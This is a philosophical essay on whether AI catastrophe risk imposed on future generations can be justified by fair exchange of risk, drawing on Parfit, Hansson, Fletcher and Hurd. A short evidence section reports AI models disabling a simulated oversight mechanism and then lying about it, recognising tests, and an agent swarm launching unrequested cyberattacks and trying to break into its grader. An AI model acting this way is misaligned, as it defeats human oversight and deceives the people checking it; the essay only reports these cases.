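# Fair exchange of risk and future generations: can AI catastrophe risk be justified to people who cannot reciprocate?

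## Why is risk that runs from one generation to later ones a special case?

The development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) falls under two parts of moral philosophy. The ethics of risk concerns when one person may expose another to danger, and intergenerational justice concerns what people living at one time owe to people living at another. Some of the people who build AI warn that it could end in catastrophe, and a large enough catastrophe would affect people born generations from now.

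Most everyday risks are mutual. A woman driving to work slightly raises the chance that a stranger in the next lane will die, and he does the same to her, but both get to use the road. One explanation of why both may drive is that they exchange risks and benefits fairly. People born in 2200 cannot take part in such an exchange with people alive in 2026, who will almost certainly all be dead by then. People alive now can greatly affect the people of 2200, or even prevent them from existing, but the people of 2200 cannot affect them in return. Fair exchange therefore does not seem to justify the risks that AI developers impose on future generations, even if it justifies the risks of driving.

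### Definitions

A *risk imposition* is an act that exposes another person to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Someone who drops a brick from a roof without looking imposes a risk on the people below, even if it hits no one. The size of a risk depends on how it is measured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists several technical senses of the term, including the probability of a bad event and its expected severity, which is the probability times the loss. A 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies is a hundred times as probable as a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die, but only twice as great in expected deaths. The choice of measure matters for AI because experts dispute the probability of a catastrophe, and one could kill everyone.

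Judging a risk *ex ante* means looking at each person's prospects beforehand, while judging it *ex post* means looking at the harms people end up with. Suppose engineers send a heavy transport over an unreinforced bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing, and the bridge holds. Nothing went wrong ex post, even though the crew had an even chance of going into the river ex ante. The two approaches can also rank options differently. Exposing one person to a 90% chance of death leads to fewer expected deaths (0.9) than exposing each of a hundred people to a 1% chance (1.0), so someone concerned only with the final toll will prefer it. Someone who looks at individual prospects will find it much worse, because it leaves one person very likely to die.

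The word *generation* can mean an age group, such as people in their twenties, or a birth cohort, such as everyone born between 1945 and 1955. *Justice Between Generations* (Meijers 2018) explains that people pass through age groups but stay in their cohort. Questions about the distant future concern cohorts. Two cohorts overlap when some members of each are alive at the same time, as a woman and her granddaughter usually are. *Non-overlapping generations* have no members alive at the same time, like the soldiers who fought at Waterloo and today's schoolchildren. *Posterity* here means people born after everyone now living has died. This excludes today's children, their children and, if any of today's babies live to a great age, most of their grandchildren.

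In *direct reciprocity*, the recipient returns a benefit to the party it came from, as when neighbours lend each other tools. In *indirect reciprocity*, the recipient passes the equivalent on to a third party, as when someone who learned to swim from an aunt teaches a nephew. Generations that do not overlap cannot reciprocate directly. Campos (2018), in *Intergenerational Justice Today*, gives the usual statement of the indirect kind, on which each generation owes something to its successors because it received something from its predecessors. Power also runs only from earlier generations to later ones. Among contemporaries the strong and the weak can change places, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes the advantage of the living over remote future people as permanent. Some philosophers allow that later people can set back the interests of the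 dead, say by wrecking something they cared about, but later people cannot make a life go worse for the person while she is living it.

### The non-identity problem

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a community choosing between two energy policies, both safe for the next few centuries. The risky policy gives people a somewhat higher standard of living for a hundred years but leaves nuclear waste in ground that may later become prone to earthquakes. The community chooses the risky policy, and many centuries later an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands.

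The community seems to have done those thousands a terrible wrong, but after several centuries, probably nobody alive under the risky policy would have existed under the safe one. Which child a couple has depends on when they conceive, since a different month means a different egg and sperm. Which couples form depends on jobs, travel, money and chance meetings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intergenerational justice cites a European Commission finding that Erasmus, a scheme that sends students to universities abroad, may have led to more than a million births since 1987. Most of those people would very likely not have existed without it. An energy policy affects many more lives than a student exchange does, and the differences multiply with each generation.

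So the policy did not make the earthquake's victims worse off. Without it they would never have lived, and Parfit stipulates that their lives are worth living even though the radiation cuts them short. If an act can wrong people only by making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, the community wronged nobody. This is the *non-identity problem*, which can arise when a policy determines who is born.

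A choice can make people worse off even if they do not exist when it is made, so the difficulty is not that the victims did not exist yet when the community chose. In an example from Meijers, Ben gives dangerous toys to a friend who is about to conceive. Her future child does not exist, but Ben still puts it at risk, and the child would have been better off without the toys. In a similar case from Parfit, a lazy technician does not check a tank of nuclear waste, and thousands of people die or suffer injury two centuries later. According to a lecture outline of his paper, *Derek Parfit, Energy Policy and the Further Future*, the same people are born whether or not the technician checks the tank. His victims therefore have the ordinary complaint that he made their lives worse.

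Decisions about how fast to develop AI resemble the energy policy much more than the unchecked tank. They change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and by 2200 such changes will have determined who exists. A woman born that year into a ruined world could blame the developers of 2026, but their defenders could reply that she would not exist if the developers had acted differently. Ex ante assessment has the same problem. To say that a decision worsened her prospects, we must compare them with her prospects without it, but without it she would never have existed.

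Philosophers have answered the nonidentity problem in several ways. Some say a policy harms people if it leaves them below a decent minimum, whatever the alternative would have been. Others separate wronging from harming, since a drunk driver who gets his passenger home safely has wronged her without harming her. A third approach compares whole outcomes instead of looking for a victim. Parfit long favoured this approach, but Campos reports that in work published after his death he moved to a principle on which one outcome is worse than another if it benefits people less than the other would have. A few writers, including David Heyd, accept that a choice cannot harm people whose existence depends on it. The problem remains among the most challenging in population ethics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*. The replies also cover different cases,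 which matters a good deal for AI.

### Three kinds of AI catastrophe

*AI catastrophe* covers three outcomes of advanced AI: human extinction, permanent loss of human control over the future, and a collapse that people survive. These outcomes differ greatly in who would be left to complain.

If extinction comes within the lifetime of people now living, later generations will never exist, and everyone it kills will have been alive at the same time as the people who took the risk, at least for a while. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intergenerational justice argues that preventing someone's existence does not harm the person who might have existed. Anyone who thinks the loss of all later generations is a further wrong, beyond the deaths, therefore needs the approach that compares whole outcomes, or something like it. A threshold of decent living does not help, because nobody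 would be living below it. But extinction could also come later. If systems built in this century lead to it in 2200, it will kill people from a later generation who had no part in creating the risk.

If humanity permanently loses control to AI, later people will exist, but in a world that humans no longer direct. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Those scenarios might end in extinction, but here the term means a separate outcome, in which humanity survives and cannot take control back. The report also distinguishes an active form, in which AI systems undermine human control, from a passive one, in which people gradually lose control by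 relying on AI for so many decisions. Life afterwards could be wretched or rather pleasant. If it is pleasant, the threshold reply does not apply, because well-fed people who can never again decide their own affairs may still be above any minimum of welfare. Their complaint, if they have one, must be about self-government.

Of the three, a survivable collapse is the most like Parfit's buried waste. Cities, industries and governments fail, many people die, and the survivors' descendants start with less. Depending on the recovery, people born a century later may live about as well as people do now, or they may still be poor and ill because of the collapse. If they are poor enough to fall below the threshold, they have a complaint under the threshold reply, even though they would not have existed without the events that led to the collapse.

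### The evidence, and who imposes the risk

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that no existing system had the capabilities for a loss of control, but they found early signs. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, gave false accounts of what they had done. Leading models had also begun to recognise when they were being tested, which makes the tests less informative. But agents lost track of long tasks, and models could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power. A loss of control would require several such abilities to work together over long periods outside the laboratory. Experts disagreed widely about how likely this was. Some thought it implausible, either because AI would never become capable enough or because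 monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Seven months later, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable AI systems, called for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) named loss of control among the serious risks and gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, and progress had quickened. The second was what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to break into the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei fears that a more capable swarm with similar tendencies could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage, and that worse could follow as systems grow stronger.

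The incident is good evidence that AI agents can do dangerous things outside a simulation without being asked. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because people would survive even the damage Amodei describes, and the step beyond that rests on his judgement of where capabilities are heading. He also runs Anthropic, which critics have accused of hype. Still, Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* records that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, who are also among those with the most to lose from a slowdown, both backed the call without endorsing the whole plan. It also records that the major companies went on investing heavily. By contrast, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, gathered in September 2024, and found many of the claims bold and unsubstantiated.

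In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger from AI depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and that they can make it very small, though never zero. If he is right, AI catastrophe is unlike an asteroid strike, a risk that nobody imposes. Developers impose the risk, and so do governments that could restrain them and choose not to. Competition blurs this responsibility, because each company can say that its rivals would go ahead anyway, but does not remove it, just as a driver who speeds because everyone else is speeding still endangers the people at the crossing.

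### Consent

Surgeons may operate on people because their patients consent, but future generations cannot consent to a risk taken now. They do not yet exist, so nobody can ask them. Nor can anyone say which people to ask, because the decision about the risk helps determine who they will be.

The lack of actual consent does not by itself make the risk impermissible. If every risk needed the actual consent of everyone exposed to it, any resident of a town could stop anyone else from driving there. The result, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk, would be a society of people blocking one another. A strict right against any increase in one's chance of being killed would have the same result. Robert Nozick, the American philosopher of rights, asked how small a probability of a rights-violating harm still violates the right, and he saw that a numerical cut-off would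 look arbitrary. In the tradition he worked in, stealing even a pin violates a right. Since that tradition sets no minimum size for harms that are certain, it has no obvious place to set one for harms that are only possible. The right not to be put at risk must therefore sometimes give way, but it is hard to say when.

A pedestrian never consented to the risk from a particular driver, but unlike a person born in 2200, she can vote on speed limits, sue after an accident, or buy a car herself. On the will theory of rights, having a right means having this kind of power, which lets the right-holder demand that others do their duty or release them from it. Future people can't do either to anyone now alive, so on that theory they have no rights against the living. On the rival interest theory, a right protects a person's interests whether or not she can enforce or waive it, which is how a newborn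 can have one. On this view, the fact that future people can't consent or object to a risk neither permits us to impose it nor forbids it.

Something other than consent has to excuse a driver for putting a pedestrian at risk. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that the driver is excused because the pedestrian belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage and in which she may impose comparable risks on others. People born in 2200 may well gain from AI, but they cannot impose any risk in return.

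## When do people who live at the same time exchange risks fairly?

Nozick asked how slight a chance of harm still violates a right. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, thinks Nozick got no good answer because the question leaves out most of what matters. Utilitarians, rights theorists and contract theorists all try to judge a risky act from the probability and value of each possible outcome. But it also matters whose life someone risks. Risking a neighbour's life to make a fortune is worse than risking one's own, even if the odds and the stakes are identical.

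Hansson therefore starts instead from the claim that everyone has a prima facie right not to have others put their health or property at risk, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. The *exemption problem* is to determine when the right is overridden. Hansson adds that an overridden right does not disappear, so a person who permissibly endangers someone may still owe her something, such as precautions or compensation.

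Hansson's approach requires a risk-taker to have a reason for exposing each particular person to a risk, whereas standard risk analysis requires only that an activity's total benefits outweigh its total risks.

### Hansson's five rules

Hansson reaches his answer by proposing a rule, finding a case it gets wrong, and revising it. The simplest rule permits a risk whenever the benefit outweighs it, even if the benefit goes to someone else. For example, a polluting factory in Sweden might do more economic good to the Swedish population than harm to its health. Under this rule, the people who live nearby have no grounds for complaint, although they suffer all the illness and receive only a fraction of the money.

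Suppose instead that nobody may expose a person to a risk unless it brings *her* a greater benefit. This rule protects the factory's neighbours, but it also forbids almost everything people do. A stranger's drive across Stockholm doesn't benefit Hansson, and it slightly raises his chance of dying in an accident or falling ill from the exhaust. The same is true of Hansson's drives for the stranger, so each could veto the other's driving, just as if every risk needed actual consent.

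Both drivers would be better off if they both gave up their vetoes, and Hansson's third rule lets them do so. It still permits a risk that benefits the exposed person, but it also permits one that is part of a system in which several people bear the same risk, provided that the exposed person gains more from the system than she loses from the risk. The stranger may now endanger Hansson on the road, because Hansson may endanger the stranger in the same way and both want to drive.

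Hansson says this allows people to exchange apples for apples, but not apples for pears. Suppose a paint factory near a woman's home emits a chemical that slightly endangers her, though she never buys paint. Another factory, far away, makes the glue she uses, and its different emissions endanger a man who buys paint but has no use for glue. They bear different risks, and neither benefits from the factory near their own home. Yet both may be better off with the two factories than with neither, and in a modern economy the chains of exchange are usually much longer. The fourth rule therefore no longer requires that people exchange the same risk, only that a person's exposure be part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

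A system can work to everyone's advantage and still be unjust. Hansson imagines a society in which one class of workers is protected and another does all the dangerous jobs. The protected class does very well, while the endangered class lives only marginally better than it would outside society. Hansson's fourth rule permits this because even the endangered class gains something. The fifth and last rule forbids it by also requiring the system to be *equitable*, which means that people exposed to risk must get a fair share of the gains.

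Hansson calls this proposal preliminary. He does not say whether a fair share means an equal gain, a gain in proportion to the danger, or something else. It is also unclear how much the "system" includes. A factory owner who removes a filter to save money makes the neighbours less safe, but they still live in a society whose risk-taking leaves them far better off than they would be in a wilderness. If that were enough, the benefits of vaccines and electricity would excuse nearly anything. But if we judge each act separately, Hansson gains nothing from the stranger's drive across Stockholm, so he could veto it again. A sensible middle course is to compare general permissions. People are better off where everyone may drive than where nobody may, and worse off where every factory may remove its filters. But someone still has to decide which permission to assess, and the result depends on whether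 it is a permission to develop new technology or to build a particular kind of AI.

Hansson returned to the subject in "Fair Exchanges of Risk", a chapter of his 2013 book *The Ethics of Risk*. The chapter begins with the defeasible right, then covers reciprocal risk impositions, and then justice and equal influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we can require an equitable system to eliminate or compensate for the social inequalities that disease and disability cause. A blind woman, for example, needs such compensation because traffic endangers her at least as much as anyone else, but she gains nothing from the general permission to drive. Audible crossings would make her safer and subsidised taxis would give her some of the mobility that drivers enjoy, and she would not have to endanger anyone in return for either.

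People can receive a fair share of the gains from a risk without having any influence over it. For example, an airport could pay the people under its flight path generously but never give them a say in where the next runway goes.

### Reciprocal risk in the law of accidents

Tort law determines when someone who injures another person must pay compensation. Some thirty years before Hansson wrote, the American legal scholar George Fletcher argued in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) that a victim has a right to compensation when the injury results from a *nonreciprocal* risk, meaning one greater in degree and different in order from the risks that the victim imposed on the injurer. Homeowners pose no danger to the aircraft above them, so if a plane falls on a house, the plane's owner must pay even if nobody was careless. Two planes in the same airspace endanger each other about equally,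 so if they collide, neither side owes the other anything unless somebody was negligent.

Fletcher used this idea to explain decisions that had seemed to have little in common. In *Rylands v. Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century English case (the shared name is a coincidence), water from a new reservoir broke into an old mine shaft and flooded the neighboring coal mine. The reservoir was lawful, and its owner was not liable for his contractors' carelessness, but the courts still made him pay. Fletcher argues that the owner had brought into mining country a danger that the miners did not pose to him. Fletcher thinks the owner would have won if he had built among mills and dams, where everyone threatened everyone else with flooding. In a Minnesota case of 1910, a captain kept his ship tied to a dock through a two-day storm. Leaving would have been foolhardy, but the court still awarded the dock's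 owner $500 for the damage the ship did. If two ships had been tied to a single buoy, they would have threatened each other equally, and neither owner would have had a claim.

Fletcher thought these cases rested on a right to equal security, which he modelled on John Rawls's principle of equal liberty. Each person may have as much security from risk as is compatible with the same security for everyone else. Neighbours must put up with the ordinary dangers of one another's dogs, children and cars, because they all create such dangers. A person who drives gives up some of his own security in order to do something riskier. Anyone who adds more danger than the others do must pay for the injuries that result.

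Fletcher thought that the injurer should pay, but not necessarily that he should have to stop the risky activity. He wrote that society may need some people to bear more risk than others, and that compensation substitutes for the security they lose. He was addressing who pays after a crash, not Hansson's question of who may fly in the first place. An airline could be entitled to impose a nonreciprocal risk on a village and still owe the villagers compensation for any damage its planes cause.

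Fletcher and Hansson do oppose the same view, that victims must bear their own losses if the risk was worth taking for society as a whole. This view was dominant in American courts by the time Fletcher wrote. Suppose streetcars occasionally jump their tracks, and preventing this would cost more than the accidents do. On this view, the company need not pay the people its streetcars hit. Fletcher wondered why streetcar passengers should prosper at the expense of innocent victims, which is very close to Hansson's complaint about the Swedish factory.

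Charles Fried, another American legal philosopher, had proposed a looser kind of exchange in *An Anatomy of Values* (1970). People who live among one another contribute to a common pool of risks, and each may draw on it by endangering others for a serious enough purpose. A father rushing a sick child to hospital may draw more than a teenager trying out a new motorbike. Unlike Fletcher's comparison, the pool doesn't require each risk to be matched by one from the same person in return. A pedestrian who burns wood in her stove and a driver who heats his house with electricity both draw on the pool in different ways. But someone has to judge how serious each purpose is, and a person too ill to do much draws very little while others still endanger him.

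### Two versions of the test

"Fair exchange" can therefore mean two things. In the *comparable-risk version*, the parties must impose risks of similar size and kind on each other. This version takes Fletcher's idea about compensation and uses it as a rule about when imposing a risk is permissible. In the *fair-share version*, the exposed person must gain from the system of risk-taking and receive a fair share of its advantages, as in Hansson's fifth rule. She does not have to endanger anyone else.

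A small example shows how the two versions differ. Ann and Ben live in the same valley. By driving, each gives the other a 1 in 100,000 chance of death every year. Each would accept a yearly risk of up to 5 in 100,000 to keep driving. Suppose one unit measures how bad it is to bear a 1 in 100,000 risk, and a unit is worth the same to both of them. If both drive, each gains 5 units and loses 1, for a net gain of 4. Their risks are equal and so are their gains, so the exchange satisfies both versions.

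If only Ann drives, she gains 5 and bears no risk from Ben, so she is 5 ahead. Ben bears her risk and gets nothing, so he is 1 behind. This arrangement fails both versions of the test, although an analyst who looks only at totals would approve it because Ann and Ben are still 4 ahead together.

Ann could compensate Ben with money or by bringing him his groceries. If this is worth *t* units to him and she gives up the same amount, she ends up with 5 − *t* and he ends up with *t* − 1. Both gain if *t* is between 1 and 5, and each gains 2 if *t* is 3. If *t* is 1.1, Ben gains only 0.1 while Ann gains 3.9, a split much like the one between the two classes in Hansson's society. Compensation of 3 satisfies the fair-share version if fair means equal, but no amount satisfies the comparable-risk version, because Ben still poses no danger to Ann.

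People can also impose similar risks on each other without anyone gaining. Suppose Ann and Ben each value driving at only half a unit. Ann gains that half unit by driving, and the risk falls only on Ben, so she has a reason to drive whatever he does. Ben has the same reason, so both drive, and each ends up half a unit worse off than if neither drove. Although the risks are perfectly reciprocal, this hardly justifies imposing them.

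| Situation | Ann | Ben | Comparable-risk version | Fair-share version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both drive | +4 | +4 | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Only Ann drives | +5 | −1 | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |
| Only Ann drives, and gives Ben 1.1 | +3.9 | +0.1 | Not satisfied | Not satisfied, if fair means equal |
| Only Ann drives, and gives Ben 3 | +2 | +2 | Not satisfied | Satisfied, if fair means equal |
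| Both drive, but each values it at 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Satisfied | Not satisfied |

All of these figures are ex ante, meaning they measure each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. If both drive and Ann kills Ben in the first year, his expected gain of 4 units will not comfort his family. A fair exchange of risks gives everyone good prospects, but some people will still die as a result.

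It also matters why Ben doesn't drive. If he could but prefers to walk, Ann can point out that he has the same permission as she has. An unused permission is worth something, though perhaps not enough to make up for the risk he bears. If he can't drive, he doesn't have even that benefit. A reviewer of the philosopher John Oberdiek's book on imposing risk writes in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, that most of us both create and bear risks whenever we drive or walk down a street, but that some pedestrians never drive and are more vulnerable as a result. The reviewer still thinks it may be too restrictive to condemn risks very often when they are reciprocal and their benefits are widely shared.

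One could even restore reciprocity by making things worse. Suppose Ben gets nothing out of driving but buys a car anyway, and drives it until he endangers Ann as much as she endangers him. Ann's gain drops from 5 to 4, Ben still has a net loss of 1, and there is no longer any objection under the comparable-risk version. Hayenhjelm (2012), in *What is a fair distribution of risk?*, explains that we want more of most goods as well as a fair distribution of them, but we want less risk, so the aim of distributing it fairly can conflict with the aim of reducing it. She would first ask whether an activity is justified, given how much risk it creates and how widely the risk spreads. Where some people still bear more risk than others, she would even things out through consent, precaution and compensation, any of which would be better for Ben than driving.

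### Can anyone compare two risks?

In *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law* (2003), the American legal philosopher Heidi Hurd argues that Fletcher's theory is incoherent. She asks what the injurer has gained at the victim's expense. Suppose a man keeps an ocelot, a kind of wildcat, and it escapes and mauls a neighbour's child. He gains nothing from the mauling. He benefited from having a dangerous pet, and he had that benefit from the day he brought it home. If this is the unfairness that compensation should correct, he ought to pay for keeping the ocelot whether or not it ever hurts anyone. People would be "taxed for risks, not sued for harms", as Hurd puts it, but tort law does not charge people for risks that never cause harm.

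This is a serious problem for a theory of tort law, but not for a test of permissible risk. Such a test applies before anyone knows whether the ocelot will escape, so it has to be about the risk.

Her other objections apply to both. One is that the risks people impose on each other are hard to compare in practice. To find out whether a pit bull's owner endangers a goldfish's owner more than she endangers him, we would have to count not just the pets but her tractor, her pond, her store of poison and everything else the two of them own. Hurd does not rely much on this objection, and she is right not to, because courts and insurers manage with rough categories.

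Hurd also objects, fatally in her view, that we must sort risks into kinds to compare them, and she finds no principled way to do it. For example, one neighbour keeps an ocelot and another hangs heavy safes over the pavement. Ocelots pounce from high places, so both could count as "risks from above", but that category also includes golf balls and pigeons. If we describe the risks more narrowly, no two of them match. Fletcher had noticed this difficulty. He thought a dog might offset a cat, but he was less sure about a car and a bicycle, or about one man playing baseball in the street while another hunts quail in the woods behind his house. He concluded that it was a matter of judgement, but Hurd thinks he should have given up the theory.

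A defender of Fletcher can compare risks by the likelihood and severity of harm instead of by kind. A safe with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone this year is more dangerous than an ocelot with a 1 in 100,000 chance, whichever direction each comes from. The figures for Ann and Ben did not depend on the kind of risk either. I think this answers most of Hurd's examples, but it weakens the comparable-risk version, which requires risks to be similar in kind as well as size. If the risk from an ocelot can offset the risk from a safe, it is hard to see why a benefit could not also offset a risk, as the fair-share version allows.

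Part of the objection remains, because probabilities also depend on how we group things. Ann's chance of killing someone differs depending on whether we count her among all drivers or among drivers with worn brakes. Hurd complains that if we simply use whichever group we have data on, the verdict will depend on which data happened to be collected. This rarely matters for cars because we have so much data, but for a loss of control over AI there is no record of past cases to count.

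Hurd also doubts that there are real risks to compare. She assumes that the laws of physics determine in advance what happens to objects the size of cars and bullets. On that assumption, a bullet that misses someone's head by an inch was never going to hit it, and calling it a risk only expresses our ignorance. If a woman walks under a hanging safe that doesn't fall, and she never learns of it, Hurd cannot see how her life has gone any worse, and concludes that no one is wronged without being harmed.

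But the man who hangs the safe does not know that it will stay up, so he has to go by the evidence he has or could reasonably get. Hansson makes a similar point against utilitarians who judge an act only by its outcome, because nobody can use that standard when deciding what to do. Hurd allows that the man may be *culpable*, or blameworthy, even if the safe never falls. She does not call this a *wrong*, because she keeps that word for unjustified harm. Lawyers who award damages may need her distinction. But people who want to know beforehand whether they may hang a safe over the pavement need to know whether they would be to blame for it, and Hurd can agree that they would.

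Other philosophers hold that the woman under the safe does have a complaint. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) describes the view of Stephen Perry, who agrees with Hurd that risks are not harms. Suppose a quarter of the men who breathe a toxin at work will fall ill. That doesn't mean each man faces a one in four chance, because some have bodies that the toxin will damage and the others do not. Yet Perry thinks that imposing a risk can infringe a right, because people's interest in not being harmed is so strong that they also have a second-order interest in keeping that interest safe, and a right can protect both. On this view, the woman has the same kind of complaint as the passenger whose drunk driver gets her home unhurt.

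### Does reciprocity matter in itself?

Even if we can compare the risks people impose on each other, it may not matter whether they are equal. Slavny (2014), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, looks to fairness, standing and causation for a moral reason to make people pay for nonreciprocal risks, and finds no compelling one. He then argues from cases that two other considerations override nonreciprocity: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the risky activity.

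Ann and Ben can illustrate both. Suppose they endanger each other equally, but Ann could remove most of the danger she creates by buying new brake pads, while Ben could reduce his only by giving up his car. If they crash because Ann's brakes fail, it seems that she should pay, even though the risks were equal. Now suppose that Ben is housebound and only Ann drives, and that she drives only to bring him his medicine, which she does unpaid. She endangers him and he poses no danger to her, but he receives nearly all the benefit of her driving. It would be perverse to hold her liable just because the risk is one-sided.

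Slavny uses the medicine example to discuss compensation, but it applies equally well to permission. Surely Ann may make the trip. If so, a one-way risk can be permissible, and comparable risk is not necessary for a fair exchange. It is not sufficient either, since Ann and Ben can endanger each other equally and both end up worse off. The fair-share version handles these cases much better because it already takes account of who benefits. It can also account for whether a risk was avoidable, at least where a precaution is less of a burden than the danger it removes. Letting people drive on worn brakes leaves everyone with less than they could have had, and the people such drivers hit can say that they did not get a fair share of what was possible.

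Whether a fair share is itself necessary is harder to settle. An ambulance on its way to a stranger endangers a visitor who leaves tomorrow and will never call one. Hansson could reply that the visitor gains from emergency services wherever he goes, even if he never uses them. On Steigleder's view, each person has a right not to be exposed by others to a risk of relevant harm without sufficient reason, and also a right, within limits, to do things that endanger others. He distinguishes risks that would damage people's well-being too much if everyone were allowed to impose them from risks whose prohibition would restrict people's freedom too much. Saving the stranger's life might then be reason enough to endanger the visitor, whether or not the visitor benefits.

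Reciprocity still has some value as a safeguard. A factory owner has an extra reason to fit a filter to his chimney if he lives downwind of it. Drivers have a reason to support speed limits because they face the same dangers they create. When only others face the danger, the people who create it lack this reason to be careful, and those exposed have to rely on the law, their own power to object, or the conscience of the people who endanger them.

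## Does risk imposed on posterity fail the test outright?

A driver can tell a pedestrian that she benefits from the roads too, and perhaps that she also puts others at risk when she drives. A company developing advanced AI can't tell people born in 2200 that they endanger it in return. The most direct argument for banning AI development on this basis is as follows.

1. A person may impose a risk on others only as part of a fair mutual exchange of risks and benefits.
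2. Posterity can impose no risk on people alive now.
3. Developing advanced AI imposes a risk of catastrophe on posterity.
4. So it is impermissible to develop advanced AI.

This argument works only on the comparable-risk version of the test, which requires the parties to endanger each other. On the fair-share version, premise 2 doesn't matter. Ann may endanger Ben, who never endangers her, if he gets a fair share of the benefits of her driving. To reach the same conclusion on that version, someone would have to show that posterity will gain too little from AI, which depends on what AI does.

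Premise 2 is hard to deny. Even if later people can set back the interests of the dead, that risk is nothing like the danger of dying in a famine, so the two would not be an exchange of comparable risks. Premises 1 and 3 are more open to doubt.

### The smallest risks

If AI had only a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe after 2150, that risk would still be too high on the comparable-risk version, because people living then impose no risk on us. A defender of this version could allow a margin and treat one in a billion as close enough to zero, but any margin would look as arbitrary as the numerical cut-off that Nozick rejected.

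A sensible margin would also have to be wide. A dam built this year may still hold back a lake after everyone who worked on it has died, and the people then living downstream will never be able to impose a comparable risk on the builders. Nuclear waste stays dangerous for thousands of years. A sea wall might protect a city for three centuries, with a small chance of failing and drowning people who would otherwise have lived further inland. The comparable-risk version forbids all of these, even though later residents would probably thank us for the sea wall.

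Philosophers who start from rights face a similar difficulty. In a chapter of *Towards the Ethics of a Green Future* (Düwell, Bos and van Steenbergen 2018), Lukas Meyer and three colleagues find a general right against being put at risk too restrictive. A highly qualified person who applies for a job makes every other applicant more likely to fail, but she does nothing objectionable. The right therefore needs qualifying, as Steigleder also argues. One qualification allows contemporaries to exchange comparable risks, as they do when they drive. It does not cover risks to posterity, so the unqualified right still applies to those risks.

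Perhaps the comparable-risk version applies only to contemporaries. Each driver gives up a veto over other people's driving and gets something in return. People who will never be alive at the same time have no vetoes to trade, so a rule about trading them may not apply, just as a rule about fair prices doesn't apply to gifts. In that case, the comparable-risk version neither permits nor forbids AI development, and premise 1 is false as a general claim.

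But many contemporaries can't return a risk either. Ben may be housebound, or a baby. Islanders may lose their homes because of emissions from countries they cannot endanger. Davidson's *Wrongful Harm to Future Generations* cites Parfit's view that we should treat harms to remote successors in the same way as harms to remote contemporaries. If polluters owe the islanders a justification even though the islanders can't endanger them, they owe one to the people of 2200 too.

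Limiting the version to contemporaries also leaves Hansson's prima facie right in place. If a fair exchange can't override posterity's right not to be endangered, the right stands unless something else overrides it, which can sometimes happen, as Ann's trip with Ben's medicine showed. The one-in-a-billion case refutes the claim that every permissible risk needs such an exchange, but not the claim that people who endanger others must be able to justify it to them.

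### When can a one-way risk pass?

The fair-share version asks whether the exposed person gains, and whether she gains enough. Let *p* be the probability that AI development leads to a catastrophe that hits a given later person, over and above any risk she would face anyway. Let *B* be what she gains from AI if there is no catastrophe, and *L* what she loses if there is one. Her expected gain is

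*N* = (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*.

She gains from the arrangement only if *N* is greater than zero, so *p* must be less than *B*/(*B* + *L*). For her share to be fair as well, *N* must be at least *s*(*N* + *G*), where *G* is the expected gain of a person alive now and *s* is the later person's fair fraction of their joint gain. If a fair split is an equal one, *s* is one half and the condition becomes *N* ≥ *G*.

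As an invented example, suppose AI would give a person born in 2200 the equivalent of five extra years of healthy life if there is no catastrophe, and she would lose 45 if there is one. Then *N* is 5 − 50*p*. Suppose also that a person alive now expects to gain four years.

| Probability of catastrophe | Later person's expected gain, in years | Does she gain? | Does she get an equal share? |
|---|---|---|---|
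| 1 in a billion | Almost 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 2% | 4 | Yes | Yes, just |
| 5% | 2.5 | Yes | No |
| 10% | 0 | No | No |
| 20% | −5 | No | No |

A one-way risk can therefore pass the test, and in this example it passes if it is no higher than 2%. Between 2% and 10%, the later person is like the endangered workers in Hansson's two-class society, who gain a little from a system that mainly benefits someone else.

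The result changes if *B* is zero, because *N* is then −*pL*, which is negative for any risk. In Parfit's energy case, the people the earthquake kills may have gained nothing from the risky policy. If so, burying the waste is wrong on the fair-share version even if the chance of a leak is one in a billion, so this version can also forbid too much. The obvious repair is to apply the test to a general permission to take small, long-lasting risks, since people in the distant future will inherit medicine and engineering from generations who had that permission. But a permission broad enough to allow burying the waste may also allow many other risks.

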